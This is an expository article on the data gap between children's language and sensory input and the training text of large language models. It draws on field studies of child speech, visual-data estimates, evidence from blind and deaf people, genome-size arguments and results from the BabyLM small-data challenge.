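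The Tsimane are an extreme case of a wider pattern. *Cross linguistic examination of young childrens everyday language experiences* cites a review that found consistently lower rates of input in rural societies than in urban ones. Cristia and colleagues summarize a study in which Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow filmed small groups of children in a Mayan village and in Chicago. Shortly after their first birthday, the Chicago children received 605 utterances an hour and the Mayan children 55, an elevenfold difference. By about two and a half, the difference had shrunk to fivefold. Most studies of language learning stop at around age three, so they could easily miss children who receive much of their conversation later.

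### Overheard speech, screens and books

Children hear many words that are not addressed to them. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Dupoux, 2016) assumes that 62 to 64 percent of the speech around American infants is addressed to them, depending on the family's social position. Counting the rest multiplies their total by about 1.6. It makes a much larger difference in communities where adults rarely address small children. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* found that children in Shipibo-Konibo communities of the Peruvian Amazon hear 3.9 minutes of speech an hour addressed to them and 16.3 minutes of surrounding speech. It cites similar studies that found 3.6 and 21 minutes for Tseltal Mayan children in Mexico, and 3.1 and 36 minutes for children on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea.

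At 150 words a minute, counting 12 hours a day, a Shipibo-Konibo child hears about 13 million words of speech addressed to them by age five, less than half of Frank's average for American children. Surrounding speech brings the total to well over 50 million, near the upper bound for children anywhere. So a child who is spoken to relatively little may still hear a great deal of language.

Nobody knows how much children learn from overheard speech compared with speech addressed to them. Cristia and colleagues cite several studies in which directed speech helped children's vocabulary more than overheard speech did. Bergelson and colleagues add that researchers have paid less attention to how overheard speech affects other parts of language. A child who hears two adults discuss the price of fish has no pointing or shared toy to show what the words mean, but the sentences follow the same rules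 for word order and verb endings as any others.

An hour a day of uninterrupted dialogue from television or other screens would add some 16 million words by age five, about half as much again as the average American child hears from adults in conversation. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, doubt that words from a television help a child learn as much as words from a parent, who can gesture or look at what they are talking about. They also find that researchers have not agreed on how much text or speech from other sources a realistic copy of a child's input should include.

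Books can double an adult's word count, though they add little to a preschooler's. Frank assumed in 2023 that a keen reader reads two or three books of 100,000 words a week, or at least 10 million words a year. Over 10 to 15 years, this raises the upper bound for a 20-year-old from 200 million words to 400 million. Books also have more unusual words and more complex sentences than conversation. Montag and colleagues found that in 6.5 million words of speech to American children, the most common 1 percent of distinct words made up 82 percent of all words spoken, while "snowboard" and "bronze" each occurred once. A child who hears twice as much everyday talk therefore mostly hears the same common words more often, and a book is more likely to supply new ones.

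### The ratio worked through

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 11.25 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. The table divides this word count by several estimates of how many words a person hears or reads. The first, third, fourth and last rows use Frank's bounds from 2023, and the second uses his average from 2026. The fifth comes from *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour from birth to adulthood, or about 15 hours of language every day for 18 years.

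| Person | Words received | Model's words for each word received |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 1,900,000 |
| Five-year-old with average input | 34 million | 330,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot of speech | 60 million | 190,000 |
| 20-year-old who hears little speech and does not read | 30 million | 375,000 |
| Adult at 2,000 words an hour | 200 million | 56,000 |
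| Well-read 20-year-old | 400 million | 28,000 |

The highest ratio is 67 times the lowest, although the model is the same in every row. Whether a child hears little or a lot has the largest effect, changing the ratio by a factor of ten. Using an adult instead of a five-year-old lowers the ratio by a factor of five to seven. The number of waking hours changes it by at most a factor of two.

Converting between tokens and words matters even less. Patel counts each word as one token, which gives a ratio of 75,000 instead of 56,000. But the usual conversion may not suit children's speech. When Frank prepared 24 million words of transcribed conversations with children for a language model, they became about 47 million tokens, nearly two per word. Converting the child's words at that rate and leaving the model's tokens as they are would lower every ratio in the table by about a third.

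Measurement error could be larger than any of these, but a person can take in only so much language. A child who was talked to at 150 words a minute for 12 hours a day, without a pause, would hear about 200 million words by age five. The model would still have received 57,000 times as much. Twenty years of uninterrupted talk for 16 hours a day would total about a billion words, reducing the ratio to about 11,000. Spending all those hours reading at twice that speed would reduce it to about 5,000. No real childhood comes close to this, so better recordings cannot eliminate the data gap for such a model. Forecasters who think the comparison is unfair have to rely on other differences, such as what the model learns beyond conversation or what the child learns through the senses.

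### How little is enough

The average amount of language children hear doesn't tell us how much they need. If a child can learn to speak from 6 million words, most of what other children hear isn't necessary for learning to speak, and people are several times more sample-efficient than the average suggests. Frank notes that a child who hears this little can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. He contrasts this with models trained on similar amounts of text, which, when he was writing, could at best produce an incoherent continuation of a passage.

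The Tsimane seem to support an even lower figure. They grow up speaking their language, and few can make up for hearing little speech in early childhood by reading, since only about 18 percent of adults are literate, according to *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing*. Marisa Casillas and colleagues found that the Tseltal children they recorded began to use single words and to combine them at the usual ages. Children therefore don't need large amounts of directed speech to start talking on time.

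The Tsimane figure covers only one-on-one conversation, so it doesn't show that 3 million words are enough to learn a language. Tsimane children also live among people who talk to each other all day. If they learn from what they overhear, their total input could be as large as an American child's, and they would be no more sample-efficient. If they learn almost nothing from it, they are the most sample-efficient language learners on record, and the training data of a 15-trillion-token model would be millions of times larger than their input.

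Cristia and colleagues did not test the children's language, so their study can't distinguish between these possibilities. They explain that some theories treat language learning as mainly practice in understanding speech, and so predict that children who receive a tenth of the usual conversation will be well behind, while theories on which a child needs only a certain minimum of evidence predict little difference. Within the United States, children who receive less directed speech know fewer words and understand speech more slowly, which favors the first kind of theory. The few results from elsewhere are mixed. Directed speech predicted vocabulary among the Mayan children and in a city in Mozambique, but not in a Mozambican village.

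Learning to speak may also require less input than building a large vocabulary. Common words and basic grammar recur so often that even a child who hears 2,000 words a day meets them many times. How often a child hears rare words depends much more on the total number of words heard. The children with the least input are therefore better evidence about how little language it takes to learn to hold a conversation than about how little it takes to learn everything an educated adult knows.

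## Whether the senses and evolution supply the missing data

Even children who hear the most speech encounter only a tiny fraction of the words in a leading model's training text. Some forecasters think this comparison is unfair because a word count leaves out other sources of data. Children see, hear and touch things all day, and they are born with brains that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If either source is equivalent to trillions of tokens, children may not be unusually sample-efficient.

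### How much a child sees

The best-known estimate of sensory data comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, in a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun assumed that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second to the brain, which comes to more than 1,000 terabytes. A language model in 2024 trained on about 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 terabytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. The child would have received more than 50 times as much data through the eyes.

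LeCun, who has since founded AMI Labs to build models that learn from the physical world, now uses a lower estimate of visual data. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports that he assumes about a million nerve fibers per eye, each carrying one byte a second rather than the ten his earlier figure implied. The new total is about 115 terabytes, roughly the size of the text used to train a current model. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* covers a 2026 talk in which he made the same comparison, although his numbers make the two amounts about equal.

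Laboratory measurements favor the lower figure. Ten bytes is 80 bits, but *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of output cells in the guinea pig's retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Rabbit cells responding to flashing spots sent 2 or 3. Knoche assumes 10 bits per fiber for people, and counts the second eye as adding 20 percent because both eyes see mostly the same scene.

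The total also depends on where along the visual pathway the data is counted. The table multiplies LeCun's 57.6 million seconds by several data rates and compares the results with 40 trillion tokens of text, which take up 80 terabytes. The first rate and the last two come from *The restless brain*, a review of research on the brain's internal activity.

| Where the data are counted | Bits per second | Total by age four | Ratio to the text |
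|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10 billion | 72,000 terabytes | 900 |
| Optic nerves, LeCun in 2024 | 160 million | 1,150 terabytes | 14 |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's later figure | 16 million | 115 terabytes | 1.4 |
| Optic nerves, Knoche | 12 million | 86 terabytes | 1.1 |
| Optic nerves, *The restless brain* | 1 million | 7 terabytes | 0.09 |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 0.07 terabytes | 0.0009 |

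The highest estimate of the sensory data a given child receives is a million times the lowest. Very high estimates usually count what reaches the eye. A forum post, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, arrives at 153,000 terabytes of vision in 30 years by assuming that 130 million light-sensitive cells each send ten bits a second, including during sleep. But the brain can't learn from anything the eye discards, so the optic nerve gives a more sensible upper limit. By that measure, a four-year-old's visual data could be anywhere from a tenth the size of a language model's training text to somewhat larger than it.

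### What the bits are worth

These totals count all the data the nerves carry, including repetition. Compression removes the repetition and leaves the smallest record from which a computer could rebuild the original. An hour of staring at a ceiling produces as many raw bits as an hour in a busy market, but would compress to almost nothing. Only part of the compressed record helps a learner with any particular skill. An hour of television static would barely compress, because no part of the picture predicts any other part, yet a child would learn nothing from it.

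LeCun's own research depends on this distinction. He explained in the 2024 interview that a program trained to predict video pixel by pixel fails because it can't guess details such as the texture of a carpet. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that a learner should discard whatever it cannot predict and work with a simpler description of the scene. If he is right, much of the child's 115 terabytes is detail that a good learner would ignore.

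Knoche estimates that a 12-year-old has received 15 times as much visual information as a model's training text contains. He compresses the text from 16 bits per token to about 4, but for vision he relies only on the compression that the retina already does. He acknowledges that this leaves in repetition over longer periods, such as an afternoon in the same room, so the ratio of 15 is probably too high. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* goes further, arguing that the raw rate is meaningless because a picture or a sound can usually be reduced to the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

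This helps explain why Patel's estimate, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, is so much lower. He doesn't show the calculation, but at 15 waking hours a day, 10 billion tokens over 18 years is about 30 a second, and 100 billion is about 300. If an image takes 300 tokens, the child takes in a new one every ten seconds at the lower rate and every second at the higher. At 4 bits per token, Knoche's rate for the optic nerves equals 3 million tokens a second.

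*The restless brain* gives another reason to take the low figures seriously. It puts what people consciously see at 100 bits a second at most, which over 18 years would be about 9 billion tokens, close to the bottom of Patel's range. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* summarizes work by Zheng and Meister, who estimate that speaking, typing and other behavior run at about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather about a billion. But people can learn from things they never consciously notice, so these figures are not an upper limit on useful data.

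LeCun would object that most knowledge of the physical world never gets into text. When Lex Fridman suggested that language might already contain enough information because it is so compressed, LeCun replied that people plan physical tasks by imagining the results, which has little to do with words. This is a good argument for giving robots data other than text. It is weaker as an account of how people learn to reason, and LeCun makes an exception for programming and mathematics, where he thinks much of the reasoning is manipulating symbols.

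More video doesn't necessarily help either. According to *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data*, a model trained on infants' head-camera video did about as well as leading models trained on 10,000 times as much footage, though such models still understand everyday physics less well than people do. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts what children see should also count the pictures and video used to train the leading AI models.

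### Children who cannot see or hear

People born blind provide a natural test of whether the volume of visual data matters. The larger the visual share of a person's sensory data, the stronger the test. Byrnes recalls that the share is more than 99 percent, though he had not checked the figure. By the forum post's count, vision supplies about 40 times as much data as touch and 900 times as much as hearing. On those figures, a blind child receives at most a few percent as much data as a sighted child. Knoche guesses instead that the other senses might double the total, in which case blindness would remove only half.

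The best evidence on blind children's early language comes from *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024). The researchers asked the parents of 40 blind children in the United States and Canada to mark on a checklist the words their child said. The children were 7 to 57 months old, perceived little or no light, and had no other diagnosis that might slow their language. The researchers then used records of 6,574 children to find the age at which a typical sighted child says as many words as each blind child did. For instance, a blind 30-month-old who said 300 words matched a typical sighted 25-month-old and so counted as five months behind.

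On average, the blind children were about seven months behind sighted children in vocabulary, and the delay was larger among older children. Individual children ranged from 11 months ahead to more than 44 months behind, and about a fifth were ahead of the typical sighted child. The blind children said much the same kinds of words as sighted children with equally large vocabularies, with similar proportions of nouns and of abstract words. The checklist has not been validated for blind children, and the data on sighted children stop at 30 months, so the delays of the oldest children are less certain.

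Seven months is a long delay for a two-year-old, so vision clearly helps. But the delay may come from missing social cues and have little to do with the amount of information vision supplies. A sighted baby can follow a parent's gaze to the thing the parent is naming, and the parent can see what the baby is looking at. Blind babies have fewer ways to show what interests them, and they usually don't start reaching toward things that make a noise until they are 8 to 12 months old, while sighted babies reach for things they see within weeks of birth. If the missing cues cause the delay, the useful part of vision is a small amount of well-timed information about what other people mean.

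The delay also doesn't seem to leave blind adults with poor language skills. Campbell and colleagues cite studies in which blind adults did as well as sighted adults on many language tasks and were faster at some. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* asserts that deaf and blind people are much worse at language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The studies of blind adults contradict the claim about language, but the claim about fluid intelligence is enough to show that a person can learn to reason without the large amount of visual data in LeCun's calculation.

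Blind people still have hearing, touch and movement, so their example doesn't show that a mind could develop from text alone. Different senses may provide much the same information about objects, space and cause. If so, a child would learn a great deal from the first sense and less from the second, and a blind child could lose most of the raw data without losing most of the knowledge.

Deafblind people, whom Byrnes also mentions, would be a stronger test. But few people are born both deaf and blind, and many who are have other disabilities. The most famous case, the American writer Helen Keller, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Her case shows how much a person can learn through touch, but it doesn't rule out that early sight and hearing helped.

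In a related argument, Patel says that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less than the 200 million tokens of language he credits to a hearing adult, yet are just as intelligent. Sign languages have their own vocabulary and grammar, so a deaf child of signing parents receives a full language from birth. That child may well receive less of it than a hearing child, because signs are visible only to someone who is looking, but Patel gives no count. If signers took in a tenth of his figure for hearing people, the data gap would be ten times larger for them.

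The argument fails for deaf children who have no language they can perceive. Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom cannot sign when the child is born. Children who first meet a usable language late in childhood often have lasting difficulty with grammar, even after many years of signing. Researchers therefore distinguish between lacking sound and lacking language. For example, *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compares children who had English or American Sign Language from birth with children who gained access to either one late.

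Evidence from deaf people thus supports Patel's claim that a person can do without sound, but not the idea that a person can do with very little language. The harm from late access to language also shows that timing matters as well as the total amount of data. Someone who starts signing at ten may see more signs by the age of 40 than a native signer sees by the age of five, and still not master the grammar as well. The brain seems to learn a first language best during a limited period, and that period could be inherited.

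### What fits in a genome

On one view, evolution supplies the missing data, so a newborn is like a pretrained model. A child would need few words because its ancestors did most of the learning, and the fair comparison would be between the child's learning and a model's fine-tuning. Patel objects that the genome is far too small to hold the result of such training.

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) calculates that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Each is one of four possible letters and so takes two bits, which makes the whole genome about 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is based on a full byte per letter, so the correction helps his case.) The brain has about 100 billion nerve cells with at least 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion in total. Picking out one cell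 from 100 billion takes 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would take 3.7 million billion bits, around 600,000 times what the genome can hold even if every letter described the brain. The list would still leave out how strong each connection is.

The genome is also too small for evolution to have given children anything like a copy of a trained network. A model with Patel's 5 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up nearly 7,000 times as much space.

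Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, agrees that the genome cannot list the brain's connections, but he does not conclude that newborns are blank slates. A short rule can specify a very large network. For example, "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbors" would wire up a grid of any size. Animals also do complicated things they had no time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

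Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability a small "genome" can carry. They trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits. They trained the genome, a second network 322 times smaller, alongside it to calculate how strong each connection in the first should be. They then used the genome to build a new copy of the large network. Before any training of its own, the copy recognized 94 percent of digits, compared with 10 percent for a random network and about 98 percent for a fully trained one. A copy built from a genome 1,038 times smaller than the large network still recognized 79 percent.

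So a trained network can be much larger than the instructions for building it, and Patel's comparison of file sizes does not by itself rule out inherited knowledge. But a 1,000-fold compression for a simple task is far less than 600,000-fold for an entire brain. The inherited ability was also fairly specific. On a harder test with color photographs, the copy started at 76 percent but improved no faster than an ordinary network would from the same score. When Shuvaev and colleagues retrained the digit network to recognize clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a random network, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. In another experiment, however, copying only the early layers, which respond to simple visual features, helped with a new task.

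That result matters for the data gap. Inherited knowledge of faces or falling objects could give a child a head start with faces and falling objects, but it wouldn't make the child quick at algebra. If people learn everything faster than machines do, they need to have inherited a better way of learning. Several candidates would fit in 750 megabytes:

- **The brain's layout.** The cortex seems to repeat a similar circuit many times, which takes few instructions. Zador suggests that inherited language areas may act as scaffolding on which a child can quickly build the grammar and vocabulary of a particular language.
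- **The learning rule.** This is the procedure by which experience changes connections. Nobody knows what rule the brain uses. Knoche notes that the biologically realistic rules proposed so far do no better on computers than the standard method for training networks, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that GPT-4 may learn by a better algorithm than people do. But the failure of researchers' guesses is only weak evidence about the rule the brain really uses.
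- **Reward signals.** Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for attention all tell a child which experiences to learn from. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued in an interview with Patel that signals of this kind were evolution's more important discovery.
- **A timetable.** Genes can control when parts of the brain mature and when they are easiest to change. The lasting effects of late access to language suggest that this timing matters.

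Video games offer some support for Marblestone's view. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must explore for a long time before scoring any points, and older learning programs made no progress. Agent57, a DeepMind program that receives an internal reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the human benchmark in that game and in 56 others. However, it needed vastly more play than a person gets, so the internal reward made the game learnable without making the program sample-efficient. Byrnes also doubts that reward signals explain much of the gap.

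### What familiar expectations are worth

The video-game experiment that Knoche cites also shows which kinds of prior knowledge help people most. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) recruited 120 new players for each version of the game. Every version had the same layout and required the player to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies.

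| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background hides which surfaces are usable | 4.7 minutes |
| Dangerous things look attractive and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 minutes |
| Background hides usable surfaces, and no two of them look alike | 7.6 minutes |
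| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All the main visual cues hidden together | 20 minutes |

Players used these cues to work out what they had to do. In the original version, nearly everyone went for the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the hardest version, the average player died 40 times, up from about 3, and moved almost at random. So many people gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay.

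In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses to finish, while a learning program needed about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. When Dubey and colleagues replaced the familiar pictures, people needed 6,500 presses and the program still needed about 4 million, so the ratio fell to about 600. If hiding every visual cue slowed people elevenfold here, as it did in the larger game, they would still be about 120 times as efficient as the program. But that remaining advantage may not come from a better learning method, because the players still had other prior knowledge, such as what the arrow keys do.

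The program also started with one helpful assumption, built in by its engineers, that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. It took nearly twice as long when things that worked the same way no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors to every part of an image. According to Zador, this design was partly inspired by the visual system of animals, so in this case engineers copied something that evolution had produced.

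The experiment cannot show how much of the human players' knowledge was inherited. They were adults who had spent decades among objects and had probably played other video games, and some of what they knew, such as that keys open doors, had to be learned. Dubey and colleagues observe that the expectations that mattered most in the game also appear earliest in childhood. Infants treat objects as connected wholes by about two months and group similar things together by three to five months, but they don't recognize particular objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. Early appearance makes inheritance more likely but doesn't prove it, because a two-month-old has already been awake for several hundred hours and could have learned from them.

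To separate inherited expectations from learned ones, researchers would have to remove the experience and see whether the expectation survives, as with the foster deer mice. Zador cites a similar result in monkeys, which preferred faces the first time they saw any. Nobody can raise a child that way, so researchers largely have to infer which human expectations are inherited.

Strong prior expectations can also be a disadvantage. In another of the team's games, with a robot and a princess, all the human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Priors save data only in a world that resembles the one they came from. To learn as quickly as a person, a machine needs priors that suit the human world, but a machine meant to discover things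 people have overlooked might do better with weaker ones.

### Evolution as data or as design

Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of learning that runs over generations, and each animal's lifetime of learning as an inner loop. Training an AI model from random parameters has to do what both loops do. On this view, a child's data includes the lives of all the child's quadrillions of ancestors.

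Evolution used a huge amount of data, but the genome could pass on only a small fraction of it. For a rough estimate, suppose each of a quadrillion animals contributed one bit, depending on whether it survived to breed. The total would be about six times what Knoche estimates a leading model's text contains after compression. But a genome holds only about 6 billion bits, so at most one bit in 170,000 could have reached the child.

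Whether to count the data evolution used or only the data it passed on depends on the question. Sample efficiency measures how well a learner uses its own experience, and a newborn inherits only a short set of instructions for building a brain, with no record of its ancestors' lives. Evolution is therefore better treated as design than as training data. Likewise, researchers don't count the decades of failed experiments behind today's network designs as part of a model's training data, although those experiments also taught them what works.

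If evolution's contribution is a design, engineers would need to find an equivalent only once and could then easily copy it into every model. The 750-megabyte limit means the inherited instructions are short compared with a trained model, which is encouraging for people like Byrnes who expect a compact discovery. However, the limit is weak evidence about how hard the instructions are to find, because even short instructions can be difficult to discover.

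The ancestors' lives matter for estimating what it would cost to repeat evolution's search. If engineers had to repeat that trial and error, each trial would mean training a new learner for roughly a lifetime and seeing how well it did. At a dollar per trial, a million trials would be cheap for an AI company, but a quadrillion would cost more than the world economy produces in several years. On this view, training on trillions of tokens may be the less expensive way to make up for what AI models don't inherit from evolution, and the example of children gives little reason to expect a cheap alternative soon.

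Engineers would probably need far fewer than a quadrillion trials. Evolution changes genes at random, and the feedback from each life is mainly the number of offspring, whereas an engineer can measure exactly where a learner goes wrong and change that part. Zador expects artificial evolution to be much faster for this reason. Knoche thinks that some parts, such as curiosity, may be simple enough to rediscover, but that the more finely tuned drives would take a lot of computation. Neither gives a figure, and the work required could range from a single good idea to a search larger than any company could afford.

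Zador suggests that the human part of the inheritance is small because language and advanced reasoning appeared within the last few hundred thousand years, too recently for much new design. On his view, most of evolution went into developing abilities that people share with mice. He concluded in 2019 that AI researchers should try to match a mouse first, after which human intelligence might be only a small step away. Language models have instead learned to write and reason without being able to do much of what a mouse can do, but they needed trillions of tokens. A model that started with a mouse's abilities might need far less text, but nobody has built one, so how much less is unknown.

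## What language models learn from child-sized text

Because language models and children have such different skills, a fair measure of the data gap would choose one skill and find how much text a model needs to learn it. The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, comes close to this. Entrants train language models on no more words than a child might hear, and all the models are evaluated on the same tests.

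### The rules and the grammar test

The challenge has two main tracks, with limits of 10 million and 100 million words. An average American child hears 10 million words of child-directed speech in about a year and a half. The larger limit is closer to what a person hears by age 13, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. Entrants may use any model and any text that fits within the limit, though the organizers supply a ready-made collection. The latest 100-million-word version has about 28 million words of transcribed conversation with children, 26 million of children's stories, 22 million of film subtitles, 15 million of simplified Wikipedia articles and 8 million of other dialogue, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

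In the first two years of the BabyLM Challenge, entrants could train on the same text as many times as they liked. Since 2025, a model may process at most 100 million words in the smaller track and 1 billion in the larger, counting repetitions, which usually means ten passes over the text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) had reported that entries scored higher the more computation they used. Hundreds of passes are unlike anything a child experiences, and they favor teams with expensive hardware.

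The main grammar test is BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs. One pair might be "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". The model assigns a probability to each word, and the product of these is the probability of the sentence. The model passes if "Mary likes her bike" is more probable. Because both sentences contain "Mary" and "bike", the rarity of those words doesn't affect the result, which depends mainly on the verb ending. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Twenty paid adults each judged 335 pairs. Individually they scored nearly 90 percent, and their combined judgments were right 96 percent of the time.

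### How GPT-BERT works

The most successful design so far is GPT-BERT, which won both tracks in 2024. Charpentier and Samuel (2024) combined two training exercises that developers normally use separately, as they describe in *GPT or BERT*. In the GPT exercise, the model reads "the dog chased the" and predicts "cat". In the BERT exercise, it reads "the dog chased the ___ up the tree" and predicts the missing word from the words on both sides.

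A BERT model normally predicts a missing word at the position of the gap, while a GPT model predicts the next word one position earlier, at the last word it has read. Charpentier and Samuel moved the BERT prediction one position earlier too. Both exercises then require the same output in the same place, so one set of parameters can learn from both. The final model did 15 gap-filling exercises for every next-word exercise. The share of tokens hidden in the gap-filling exercises fell gradually from 30 percent at the start of training to 15 percent.

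Models can learn more from a small amount of text by filling gaps, because the software can hide different words each time the model returns to a sentence. This probably helps explain why so many passes were useful. The larger model trained for 15,625 steps with an average of 2 million tokens per step, or 31 billion tokens in total. Assuming four tokens for every three words, that is about 230 passes over 100 million words. The smaller model made nearly 1,200 passes over its 10 million words.

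### Common grammar and rare grammar

GPT-BERT scored 81 percent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. In a September 2026 review of this research, Bazin and colleagues conclude that models limited to 100 million words do not consistently match people on any test of grammar. But they find that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, RoBERTa models trained on 100 million words scored 80 percent, and the original RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, scored 86 percent. GPT-BERT reached roughly the same 86 percent with about 1/300 of the original's text. The comparison is approximate because the two groups may not have used exactly the same test items, but it supports Knoche's argument that developers use so much text partly because they have had little reason to use less.

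Much of the saving seems to depend on repetition. Under the ten-pass limit, the 2025 winners scored 71 percent at 10 million words and 77 percent at 100 million. The winner of the smaller track was a modified GPT-BERT that trained more on the words it predicted least well. Different training text is unlikely to explain its lower score, because Charpentier and Samuel's 10-million-word model lost only 0.2 points when they trained it on the organizers' collection alone. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no 2025 entry in the larger track beat the organizers' own ten-pass version of GPT-BERT on the average of the language tests. Scores had improved by May 2026, when the best English BLiMP score in that year's 100-million-word track was 80.75 percent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). That paper's own model scored 86 percent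 on a similar test in Quebec French.

BLiMP mostly covers grammar that appears in almost any text. Models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. For example, to turn "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who had heard only simple sentences might conclude that the first auxiliary verb always moves, and ask, "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to rule out such mistakes, so they must be born with some knowledge of grammar. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

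Yedetore and colleagues tested the argument by training two small models on 9.6 million words of conversation with children. When the two rules gave different questions, one model preferred the correct rule 26 percent of the time and the other 15 percent, according to scores that Bazin and colleagues collected. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) built a wider test of this kind of grammar, including question formation and the rule for when "want to" can become "wanna". A GPT-2 model, an older OpenAI design, scored 65 percent overall after 10 million words and 69 percent after 50 million. On question formation it barely beat chance, and more text did not help. The researchers also gave models three kinds of built-in bias, two of them specific to language. These improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently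 help with the rare constructions.

These particular models, trained on this much text, do not learn the rule that children learn. A model with a different design might learn it, as might a learner with access to what the speaker meant, so these failures do not show that Chomsky was right. But the results contradict the popular claim that language models have already refuted his argument, since the models that handle such sentences well have trained on far more text than any child hears.

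### Meaning and knowledge of the world

Other BabyLM tests cover meaning. EWoK tests whether a model can tell plausible from implausible statements about a described situation, such as statements about where an object must be after someone moves it. COMPS tests whether a model applies what it knows about a category to a new member of it. In the entity-tracking test, a text describes someone moving objects between boxes, and the model must choose the correct description of a box's contents.

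The table gives scores for two models trained on 10 million words, the organizers' GPT-2 baseline and a compact variant of GPT-BERT. The scores come from the July 2026 leaderboard results in *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026).

| Test | Score from guessing | GPT-2 | Looped GPT-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 50 | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| EWoK (world knowledge) | 50 | 50.6 | 49.1 |
| COMPS (properties of things) | 50 | 51.8 | 51.0 |
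| Entity tracking (five choices) | 20 | 19.1 | 15.8 |

Both models have clearly learned some grammar, but they score near chance on everything else in the table. More text helps a little. GPT-BERT scored 58.4 percent on EWoK after training on 100 million words. Two years of new designs later, when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the best score in the 100-million-word track was 59.5 percent.

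The 2025 results show a similar split at 100 million words. Some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which had trained on far more text. But they fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, even after extra training on up to 10,000 worked examples per task. In a separate study that Charpentier and colleagues describe, models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, such as being relevant and truthful.

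The organizers had hoped to replace the extra GLUE training with instructions and examples in the prompt, but models of this size could not use them reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the mechanism behind such in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Some versions of GPT-BERT did show weak signs of in-context learning. Given 20 labeled examples of positive and negative text, they beat a baseline that always chose the more common label by up to 5.7 percentage points.

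GPT-BERT's own writing also shows that a model's grammar can be much better than its knowledge. When Charpentier and Samuel had it continue a passage about Brazil, it wrote, "One of the most famous indigenous groups in Brazil is the Brazilian people." The sentence is grammatical but false. In another attempt, the model put the Peruvian city of Cusco in Guatemala.

### Learning from twenty families

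BabyLM text is the size of a child's input, but it isn't a record of what any one child heard. Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts of what particular children heard, recorded in 20 English-speaking families whose children wore head cameras at home. The study used only the words, which speech-recognition software had transcribed. The transcripts ranged from about 1,200 tokens to about 726,000. The researchers trained a separate model on each family's transcript, others on mixtures of families, and one on all 2.8 million tokens. They repeated this with two sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-BERT, running each experiment five times from different random starting points.

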